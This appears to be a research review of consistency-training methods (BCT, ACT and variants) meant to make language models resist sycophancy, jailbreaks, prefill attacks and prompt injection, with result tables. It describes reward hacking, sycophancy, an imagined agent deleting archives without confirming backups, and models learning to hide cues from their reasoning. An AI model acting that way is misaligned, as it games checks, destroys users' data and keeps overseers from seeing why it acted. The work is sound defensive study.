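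The first kind was *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. The second was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, here risky financial advice, becomes harmful more broadly. For *spurious correlation*, the models learned from restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" went with a positive rating, and then relied on that pattern where it no longer held. For *sycophancy*, they learned from about 20 examples to confirm users' correct answers to greatest common divisor problems, and then confirmed wrong ones too.

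Two of the seven methods, BCT and ACT, use pairs of clean and cued prompts. In the other five, the model generates its own training labels:

- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* produces three answers with different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- *Multi-view consistency* asks for an answer plainly, with step-by-step reasoning and as structured data. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
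- *Self-refinement* has the model improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model grade its answer and puts the grade in front of it.

None of these five compares a clean prompt with a cued one, so they provide less evidence about pressure than BCT and ACT do. In the table below, each cell under a method shows the share of runs in which the misbehaviour became rarer, followed by the average change in percentage points. All the results after training come from the smaller models.

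| Misbehaviour | Average rate before | Five label-generation methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 58% (−9.1) | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 61% (−1.8) | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 46% (−0.3) | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 24% (+4.2) | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, while sycophancy mostly rose. The label-generation methods had small average effects that varied a lot between runs. Of these methods, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking the most, by 27.7 points on average with a standard deviation of 28.6. BCT and ACT had much larger effects, though BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance.

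The large falls under BCT and ACT may have occurred partly because the models lost the ability to exploit a grader. After training, the BCT models averaged 25.7% and the ACT models 28.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%. It is unclear how much ability the training destroyed, because Africa and Mani's tables conflict. The 482 runs with the other five methods average about 52% on MMLU when grouped by method, but about 33% when grouped by base model. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse with their own versions of BCT and ACT.

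Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to the quality of the clean answers used as anchors. Irpan and colleagues started from normally trained models, whose clean answers were usually fine, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and often behaved badly on clean prompts too. This explanation may be right, but it doesn't fit the example pair they print. Its clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has no opinion to endorse. General damage to the models' abilities may have contributed, since a model that can't work out a divisor will struggle to correct a wrong one.

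The anchor may also help explain why emergent misalignment fell. The models learned to give risky advice from prompts in which the user claimed to be willing to take big risks. BCT and ACT then trained them towards their own behaviour on prompts without that claim. If their advice was milder on those prompts, we would expect this training to reduce emergent misalignment.

Model size and prior training also affected the results. With the five label-generation methods, reward hacking rose in all ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed in the version trained to follow instructions. The result for the instruction-trained version is more relevant to agents, which normally run on such models.

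### Does picking the best answer help?

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes misbehaviour more common. Take one prompt $x$, sample $k$ independent answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$, and keep the answer $Y^*$ with the highest score $S$. Let $M(Y)$ be 1 if an answer is misaligned and 0 if it is not, and define

$$\eta(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(M(Y)=1 \mid S(Y)=s,\, x\big)$$

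Here $\eta(s)$ is the chance that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, picking the highest-scoring of $k$ answers gives a misalignment rate at least as high as picking one at random, and the rate never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the reverse holds. The proof uses the fact that the misalignment rate of the chosen answer is the average of $\eta$ at the highest of the $k$ scores. That score tends to rise with $k$, so the rate moves in the same direction as $\eta$.

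Suppose an agent's plans are unsafe 10% of the time. Half of the plans sound confident, and 15% of those are unsafe, compared with 5% of the hesitant ones. The developer samples three plans and keeps a confident one if there is one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. The chosen plan is then unsafe with probability $0.875 \times 0.15 + 0.125 \times 0.05$, or about 14%. If the rates for confident and hesitant plans were swapped, the same procedure would lower the unsafe rate to about 6%.

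In most cases in the experiments, the score was only weakly related to misalignment: $\eta$ varied by less than 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest, too little to explain the large changes in behaviour. Using more candidates didn't reliably help. With self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B, the reported reduction in reward hacking was 22.0% with one candidate and 7.3% with 16.

Africa and Mani therefore tried fine-tuning on one answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Most of the label-generation methods did no better on reward hacking. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause of the improvements is a *distributional shift*, meaning that the self-generated labels as a whole differ from the model's usual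 output, and training on them changes the model whichever candidate is selected. This doesn't explain the results of BCT, which cut reward hacking by 34.4 points more than plain self-training in matched runs.

Sycophancy didn't rise under plain self-training, and Africa and Mani infer that selection amplifies it. Runs in which an outside reward model did the selecting give this some support, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20. But their results don't all fit this explanation. Sycophancy rose by 6.0 points under self-rewarding, which in the main experiment generated one answer and selected nothing, and it fell by 1.7 points under diverse decoding, which does select.

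The proposition is more useful for designing a filter. The jailbreak filter also selects answers, scoring them by how safe a judge rates them. Selection helps when higher-scoring answers are more likely to be safe, which is true if the judge is any good. Scoring by confidence or polish gives no such assurance, because a confident agent may be the one that skips the check.

### Improving the anchor first

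It is an open question whether consistency training would weaken or entrench an agent's everyday carelessness. Africa and Mani suspect that it suppresses brittle behaviour, which varies from one answer to the next, and strengthens stable behaviour. In their data, the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Deleting the largest old folder without asking could well be a stable habit, but they didn't test agents with tools.

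They recommend dealing with stable failures before consistency training, through supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback. One way to do this is to use safe answers from a stronger model, though a test on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B gives some reason for caution. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the self-generated labels with labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, the reported reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%.

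The honesty plan in Chen and colleagues improves the training targets without a second model. The model generates its clean answers under a short instruction to be honest, and the trainer then removes the instruction so that the model learns to answer honestly without it. A developer could tell the database agent to confirm a working backup before deleting anything, record its neutral runs, and train it on them with the instruction removed. This goes beyond plain consistency training because the agent learns to match its behaviour under good instructions.

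Both the neutral and the pressured prompts need these better targets. Otherwise the agent could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions a demo, and keep deleting archives when nobody is in a hurry. The honesty plan guards against this by also training on the plain version of a request wherever the model already gives way without pressure.

Consistency training can also affect behaviour that the developer wasn't training. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after Africa and Mani's consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Chen and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's work as a reason to monitor several failures at once. When they had an AI agent create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they measured ten kinds of failure and rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. For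 the database agent, the equivalent rule would reject any retrained version whose rate of unchecked deletions in neutral situations is higher than the original's, even if its caution gap has closed.

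## Training on the model's own clean answers

The simplest way to train on a set of filtered pairs is BCT, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model wrote itself. The trainer takes three steps:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its answer, before any training.
2. Attach that answer to the cued prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer when it sees the cued prompt.

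In an example from Irpan and colleagues' forum post, the model answers "4" to "What is 2+2?" The trainer then teaches it to answer "4" even when the prompt adds that a maths expert usually answers 5. Similarly, the trainer would record the database agent's question about a backup, then teach the agent to ask it when the request mentions the demo.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* writes the loss as a sum over all the cued versions of a request. For a single version, it is

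$$\ell(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt and $\hat{x}$ is the cued one. The model with its original parameters $\theta_0$ produces the answer $y$ to $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to $y$ given $\hat{x}$. The answer $y$ stays fixed during training and serves as the target for the model's response to the cued prompt.

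This is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the recorded answer is "No backup found. May I delete the archive?" In the pressured version, the agent is about to call the delete command, so it gives the first token, "No", a probability of only 10%. That token adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. The rest is easy to predict after "No", so ten more tokens with a probability of 90% each add only about 1.1 in total. About two-thirds of the loss therefore comes from the token where the agent chooses between asking and deleting. The other ten tokens also contribute to the loss, so the agent learns the wording along with the decision.

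### The original experiment

Chua and colleagues developed BCT to stop models from rationalising. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked about the effects of an oil spill, it reasoned that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt hinted at a different option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and adds nutrients, without mentioning the hint.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue, a remark in which the user suggests an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the remark. The suggested option was random and sometimes correct, so the model had no reason to treat a suggestion as evidence for or against an answer. The training set had 10,000 pairs, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. It also had 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, which helped preserve its general behaviour.

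Training a model on its own output can change it even when the prompts contain no cues. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same kind of clean answers, paired with clean prompts. They tested the control and the consistency-trained model on questions from datasets not used in training, with the trained cue and eight new ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

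| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The chat history shows the model giving a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
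| Bets in the examples turn out as the odds suggest, then one doesn't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight new cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of the new cues by an average of 37%. The control shows that about a third of each improvement came from self-training alone (7 of the 20 points for the trained cue and 5 of the 16 for the new ones). The rest came from pairing clean answers with cued prompts.

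"Are you sure?" is the cue most like pressure on an agent, because the user pushes the model to change course without giving it new information. The model gave in 50% of the time before BCT and 17% afterwards, though the training did not include this cue.

BCT barely helped when the prompt included a ready-made argument for the wrong answer. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas other cues only draw it towards an option. It may therefore be harder to train an agent to resist a manager who explains at length why the old orders no longer matter than one who is just impatient. BCT also did no better than the control on bias from answer order, perhaps because the prompt contains no text that the model could learn to ignore. It may fail against accumulated pressure for the same reason.

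The model also did not become more consistent in general. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten paraphrases, the entropy of its answers rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, where zero means the same answer every time. The control's entropy rose by the same amount. A developer who wants resistance to both deadlines and threats should probably train on both.

Variety of wording mattered more than the number of pairs. The average reduction on new cues fell from 37% to 20% when training used one phrasing of the suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases, but only to 34% when it used just 2,000 pairs in a mixture of 100,000 examples. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* reports that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect.

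BCT also reduced biased reasoning that is coherent and supports its conclusion, which is the hardest kind to catch. Chua and colleagues read 971 chains of reasoning about MMLU questions, without knowing which model had written them, and found this kind of reasoning in 27.2% of the original model's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. A human reviewer could easily approve such reasoning, just as they could approve an agent's plausible explanation of why it needn't check for a backup.

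The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on clean prompts went from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control did no better. The exception was a group of tasks in which the model must follow an instruction that looks like a mistake, such as copying a sentence with its errors intact. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, and to 49.5% in the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore user text that seems misleading, even when it is an instruction.

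### Sycophancy in newer models

Irpan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Flash's step-by-step thinking turned off. They trained on the same question sets as Chua and colleagues, with prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They then tested each model twice on MMLU, measuring how often it avoided a wrong answer suggested in the prompt and how accurate it was without the suggestion.

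They compared BCT with ACT, *direct preference optimization* (DPO) and fine-tuning on stale targets. DPO uses two answers to each cued prompt and makes one more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred answer came from the clean prompt and the other from the cued prompt. The stale targets were answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. Each cell shows the percentage of suggestions avoided, then MMLU accuracy. The 95% margins are about one point either way.

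| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 61.0 | 70.4 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 65.9 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
| BCT | 61.7 / 61.6 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |
| ACT | 64.0 / 58.6 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| DPO | 72.0 / 60.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 89.6 |
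| Stale targets | 61.8 / 52.8 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

BCT made all five models less sycophantic. On Gemma 3 27B, avoidance rose from 67.8% to 79.5% and accuracy rose slightly. On Flash, avoidance rose by 3.2 points and accuracy fell by 1.2. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models but had no clear effect on Flash's sycophancy.

DPO was the most effective method on the smallest model but made Flash much more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues don't explain this. Possibly it happened because Flash already resisted most suggestions, so the "worse" answer in most of its training pairs was a good one, and DPO pushed the model away from it. Models that resisted more suggestions at the start also generally gained less from DPO, which fits this explanation. The same reasoning would apply to agents, so a developer who uses DPO should first drop the pairs in which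 the agent stayed safe under pressure.

A model will sometimes pick the suggested wrong answer even without the suggestion. Flash got 9.7% of the plain questions wrong. If the suggestion is chosen at random from three wrong options, Flash would pick it about 3.2% of the time without being prompted. With the suggestion, it picked that answer 14.0% of the time, so the suggestion accounted for about 10.8 points. After BCT, the same calculation gives 7.2 points, a reduction of a third. For Gemma 3 27B, the reduction is 44%.

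Two other papers found smaller reductions in bias than the 86% that Chua and colleagues reported. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* reports that BCT reduced the same kind of bias by 36% to 72% on three other models. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also reports smaller reductions, and suggests this may be because its test questions were much harder than its training questions. Nobody has isolated the cause, but for a known cue, a reduction of between a third and three-quarters seems more realistic than 86%.

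The benefit for new cues is even less reliable. That same paper trained two models on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer. BCT reduced the average effect of five new cues on Llama 3.1 8B, but not on OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. One cue, a chat history in which the model had already given a wrong answer, became more effective on the OpenAI model after BCT. This was the only cue that spanned several turns, which is discouraging for agents because their context is mostly a record of their own earlier steps.

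### Fresh and stale targets

A developer could instead have experts or another model write the target answers once and reuse them for every new model. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a dataset goes out of date. *Specification staleness* occurs when the developer changes the rules for how the model should behave, because training on the old answers still teaches the model the old rules. *Capability staleness* occurs when the answers come from a weaker model, because training on them can make a better model worse.

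Suppose a company decides that its database agent must get a second engineer's approval before any deletion. The old target answers would still teach the agent to ask only one engineer. With BCT, the developer first teaches the agent the new rule on ordinary requests, then records its neutral runs again. The new targets then include the second approval. The developer has to rerun and recheck the neutral situations, but nobody has to rewrite the pressure dataset by hand.

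The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers cut Flash's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, close to the 67.9% that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored on a small sample of MMLU questions in Chua and colleagues' tests. Flash seems to have fallen to its teacher's level, but training on the same answers lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by only 1.7 points and Gemma 2 27B's not at all, though both had started well above that level.

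GPT-3.5-Turbo was also an unusually old source. In their jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues took the stale targets from the previous generation of Google's models, and MMLU accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with BCT. Targets from a recent model therefore seem to do little damage to general ability. They may still follow outdated rules, though, and that may matter more for caution, because a developer's policy on what an agent may delete can change much faster than its models become obsolete.

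Fresh targets also work better against sycophancy. Training on the old answers left Gemma 2 27B exactly as sycophantic as before, while training on its own answers raised its sycophancy avoidance by almost ten points. Irpan and colleagues don't explain why. But fresh targets come from the model as it was when training began, so they gradually stop matching what it would generate as its weights change.

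### What the fixed wording teaches

BCT trains the model to reproduce one recorded answer. If the agent would have written "Before I delete this, do you have a backup?", the loss still pushes it towards "No backup found. May I delete the archive?", even though both are equally careful. The model may therefore learn to associate certain phrases with the training prompts without learning to disregard pressure.

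*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* argues that this happens, and that models trained on fixed answers tend to memorise the surface of their training data. In one example, the words "THE ANSWER IS C" were inserted into a question about how inflation affects saving. A BCT-trained Qwen3-8B reasoned that inflation forces households to save more, which is the incorrect option C. The evidence for memorisation is mostly indirect. BCT reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 11.2%, a smaller reduction than a method that trains on the model's current responses achieved, but weaker results on new questions can have causes other than memorisation.

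Some results count against simple memorisation. Chua and colleagues' model resisted cues that looked nothing like a user's suggestion. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that list biographical facts about a person, which can lead a model to answer as if it were that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 pairs about Hitler, using the answers it gave without the facts as targets. Afterwards it no longer took on the identity of any of the 44 figures in the test, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. BCT can teach more than a set of phrases, but how much more seems to depend on the model and the cue.

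The recorded answer also never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one. If the agent starts its reasoning with "The engineer is in a hurry, but", those words don't match the recorded answer, so training makes them less likely, even when the agent goes on to resist the pressure.

A model could satisfy this training by no longer being influenced by the cue, or partly by no longer mentioning it. The second would make it harder for developers to find out why an agent acted by reading its reasoning. For example, an agent that deletes the archive because of the demo might have said so before training, but afterward might write only that the archive looks unused.

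Chua and colleagues could not test this well, because GPT-3.5-Turbo almost never mentioned the cues even before BCT training. When it followed a user's suggestion, it acknowledged the suggestion in 4% of 84 responses. The BCT model did so in none of 42, but a difference of about three responses is weak evidence.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* provides better evidence. It measures how often the response mentioned the cue at all when the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue favoured. BCT substantially lowered this rate in both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, for the trained cue and, on average, for the new ones. A control trained on clean prompts mentioned the cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the drop.

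The drop may overstate the harm. Both models got more than 80% of the test questions wrong, and on questions that hard, a model often switches answers by chance. If BCT removes many of the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance, and a model has less reason to mention a cue that didn't influence it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a method in the same paper that scores only the final choice reduced the effect of new cues at least as much as BCT did, and the models kept mentioning the cues.

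Training an agent on answers that ignore the cue has another drawback, which these experiments don't measure. A good reply to the engineer with the demo might be "I know you have ten minutes. I can't confirm a backup, so I've cleared the temporary files for now." The recorded answer can't include that reply because the engineer never mentioned a demo in the neutral version. BCT would therefore teach the agent to respond as if she had said nothing about time. Developers can edit the recorded answers, as Gautam and colleagues did in another experiment to make the tone suit the conversation. An edit could acknowledge the deadline and keep the same decision, but the target would then no longer be purely the model's own answer.

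## Training on internal activations instead of words

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to match its activations on the cued prompt to those on the clean one. Unlike BCT, it needs no recorded answer, so the model words its own reply. If the database agent's internal state is nearly the same after reading the request with the demo as without it, the agent should still ask about a backup.

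### Copying activations by hand

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They used *activation patching*, in which a researcher saves a model's activations on one input and writes them over its activations on another. If the output changes, the replaced activations carried information that affects it.

The researchers took MMLU questions with and without a remark favouring a wrong answer, and padded the prompts to the same length. They then ran Gemma 2 2B on the prompts with the remark, replacing its activations with those from the prompts without it, at every layer and every prompt token. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20 reduced this to 65%. A model attends to the prompt at every layer as it generates an answer, so information about the remark could still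 reach the answer through the earlier layers.

Patching everything is almost the same as deleting the remark, so 86% is roughly the most that perfect matching could achieve on this model. Patching requires a clean version of every prompt users send, so it isn't a practical defence. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided 64% of suggestions, about 40% of the improvement that patching gave.

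### The ACT loss

For a clean prompt $x$ and its cued version $\hat{x}$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|\, h_{\theta,t,l}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}(\hat{x})$ is the residual-stream activation at token $t$ after layer $l$ when the model in training processes the cued prompt. The second term is the activation of the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, at the matching token of the clean prompt. Each activation is a list of numbers, and the double bars give the distance between the two lists. For the short lists (2, 1) and (3, 3), the squared distance would be $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The loss averages the squared distance over all layers and matching tokens.

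The *stop-gradient*, $\mathrm{sg}$, tells the training software to treat the clean activations as constants, which makes them the anchor.

When Irpan and colleagues matched all the tokens, training became unstable, so they matched only the longest run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. A model reads from left to right, so a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Tokens before the cue therefore have the same activations in both prompts, and the cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. That leaves the tokens after the cue, which appear in both prompts and whose activations the cue can change.

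The position of the cue therefore matters. If the engineer writes "A client demo starts in ten minutes. Please free 200 gigabytes", the two versions share the whole second sentence. If she mentions the demo last, they share only the formatting tokens that close her message and open the agent's reply. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT worked less well on jailbreaks that add text at the end, though it still reduced them.

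ACT doesn't teach fixed wording because its loss never involves a reply. In a few examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ACT model explained its refusals more fully than the BCT model, and more often played along with a role while withholding the dangerous information. An ACT-trained agent might therefore still be able to tell the engineer that it knows about her demo. The training doesn't target the activations on the demo sentence, so the agent can refer back to it while writing.

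### Does ACT do the same thing as BCT?

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in the Gemma models, so Irpan and colleagues tested whether they change a model in the same way. They tracked both losses during each kind of training on Gemma 3 4B. BCT moved the clean and cued activations further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss.

Even if the methods work differently, using both did not protect Gemini 2.5 Flash from jailbreaks better than using BCT alone. The attack success rate was 6.6% with both and 5.7% with BCT alone, and the rate of answering harmless requests hardly differed (75.7% and 75.5%). Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT dominated the training because they gave ACT's loss a weight of only 0.0001, the value that worked best when they used ACT alone. Gautam and colleagues also tried alternating between methods and applying one after another, and neither helped.

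Irpan and colleagues also tried updating only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers. The model avoided 60.0% of suggestions, down from 64.0%, while its accuracy on plain questions rose from 58.6% to 60.0%. The combined score for the two measures fell from 0.612 to 0.600. Sycophancy therefore doesn't seem to arise only in the later layers, but the difference in scores is small.

### Matching MLP states and attention patterns

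Each layer of a language model has two main parts. *Attention* lets a token gather information from earlier tokens, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. ACT matches the running total after both parts. Gautam and colleagues developed one method that matches states inside the MLP (MLPCT) and another that matches attention patterns (AttCT):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\cos\big(\tilde{m}_{l,t},\, m_{l,t}\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Att}} = \frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{l,h,t}\mathrm{JSD}\big(A_{l,h,t}\,\|\,\tilde{A}_{l,h,t}\big)$$

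The sums run over $L$ layers and $n$ shared tokens, and the attention loss also sums over the $H$ heads, which are separate attention units within a layer. A tilde marks the cued prompt. In the first loss, $m$ is the list of numbers halfway through the MLP, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, whatever their size. In the second, $A$ is the probability distribution of a head's attention over the tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical and can't exceed a fixed maximum.

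Both methods freeze the original model and train small matrices added to its attention parts. Switching these matrices off restores the original model, which supplies the clean targets. Because the MLP is frozen, MLPCT can work only by changing what attention passes to the MLP.

Before training, a suggestion made Gemma 3 4B pick the suggested answer 53 percentage points more often. MLPCT cut this to 7 points with the cosine distance and to 16 with the squared difference that ACT uses. MLPCT also worked better when it matched all the layers than when it matched only the later ones. For AttCT, matching the last quarter of the layers worked at least as well as matching all of them.

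Gautam and colleagues compared the methods on five models. The first two columns of figures show how much of the original bias towards a suggested answer remained after training. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users on a separate set of opinion questions, where 50% means no sycophancy.

| Training | Bias left, held-out questions | Bias left, MMLU | Agreement on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
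| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 79% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The internal methods almost eliminated the bias they trained against, but the models still agreed with most of the opinions. BCT's low scores are puzzling because it left Gemma 3 4B's bias on MMLU almost unchanged (52.0 points before and 52.4 after), yet clearly reduced sycophancy in the same model in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. BCT may have had too little training here, so the table is poor evidence that internal methods are better.

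The new methods also had side effects. In the test with biographical facts, MLPCT stopped the model from taking on anyone's identity, but the model's alignment score with facts about harmless figures such as Einstein fell from 90 to 60 out of 100. Training against jailbreaks with AttCT lowered the average attack success rate on one test from 35% to 27%. But in Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything, the rate rose from 6% to 27%. Only 65 training prompts had passed the filter for that model.

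AttCT is based on the idea that a cue draws attention away from the request. Gautam and colleagues found that jailbreak text did this in three models, but by about as much when the model refused as when it complied. The shift in attention therefore doesn't explain why a jailbreak succeeds, even if matching attention sometimes helps to stop it.

### One shared correction, and a different one from BCT

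ACT, MLPCT and AttCT match different internal values but seem to change the model in much the same way. When Gautam and colleagues trained a model with one of these methods, the losses for the other two also fell, whereas training with BCT mainly reduced BCT's own loss.

They then compared the changes directly, using 300 sycophancy prompts and versions of Gemma 3 4B trained with each method. For each method $m$ and part of the network $c$, they measured the average shift in activations that training caused:

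$$\Delta_c^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_c^{(m)}(x) - h_c^{(\text{base})}(x)\big]$$

Two shifts have a cosine of 1 if they point in the same direction, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In a middle layer, the shifts from the three internal methods had an average cosine with each other of about 0.75 for the attention output and 0.79 for the MLP output. Their average cosine with the shift from BCT was close to zero in that layer and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a deeper one. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions didn't produce the direction that the internal methods shared.

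The shared change also affects the model's answers. Gautam and colleagues took prompts that a model trained on internal activations answered correctly and the original model got wrong. Copying a single middle-layer activation from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the difference in accuracy.

The contrast with BCT is harder to interpret because BCT barely changed Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy in these experiments. BCT's shift may look different because the correction didn't succeed. Irpan and colleagues' result is better evidence, since their BCT worked on the same model and still moved the clean and cued activations apart.

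### When the attacker writes the start of the reply

In a *prefill attack*, someone supplies the opening words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. These words come after the prompt, so they cannot affect the prompt's activations, which are the same with and without the attack. The internal losses are therefore zero from the start, and the model learns nothing from them.

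BCT can train on the attack because it works at the positions where the added words take effect. In this experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained the model so that its next-word prediction at every point in the supplied opening matched the original model's prediction at the start of a fresh reply. The figures are the percentage-point increases in each model's compliance rate when it received a prefill.

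| Training on prefill attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 |
| AttCT | 46 | 36 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 |

ACT made Gemma much worse. A loss of zero doesn't explain this, because it should leave a model unchanged. MLPCT alone damaged the models' general performance. Combining it with BCT brought the figure to zero, but BCT had also done that alone.

An agent can get into a similar position without an attacker. Once it has written "I'll delete the archive now", that sentence is part of its context and makes deletion more likely. The sentence has no counterpart in the neutral run, so ACT can't train on it directly.

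### ACT in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. BCT has to train on all of that text, often thousands of tokens, while ACT can stop at the end of the prompt. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared the two methods on five reasoning models. They trained one set of models against jailbreaks and another against *prompt injection*, in which a document or other text that the model should only process contains its own instructions.

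Shah and colleagues used jailbreaks that reworded the whole request, so the clean and cued versions shared only about six formatting tokens at the end. ACT matched the activations on those tokens at every layer. To protect ordinary behaviour, the researchers applied the same loss to harmless prompts paired with themselves, which keeps the trained model's activations on those prompts close to the original model's. The jailbreak set had about 100 attack pairs and 100 harmless prompts, and the injection set had 500 of each.

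They tested the models on fixed attacks and on adaptive ones, for which they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. An injection counted as successful if any of 8 attempts worked, and a jailbreak if any of 40 did. The table gives the results without a defence, with ACT and with BCT. The MMLU scores are for the models trained against jailbreaks.

| Model | Injection success (none / ACT / BCT) | Jailbreak success (none / ACT / BCT) | MMLU (none / ACT / BCT) |
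|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 63 / 81% | 100 / 14 / 36% | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 / 59 / 94% | 100 / 0 / 30% | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91 / 50 / 43% | 97 / 0 / 15% | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 / 37 / 57% | 94 / 1 / 1% | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7% |
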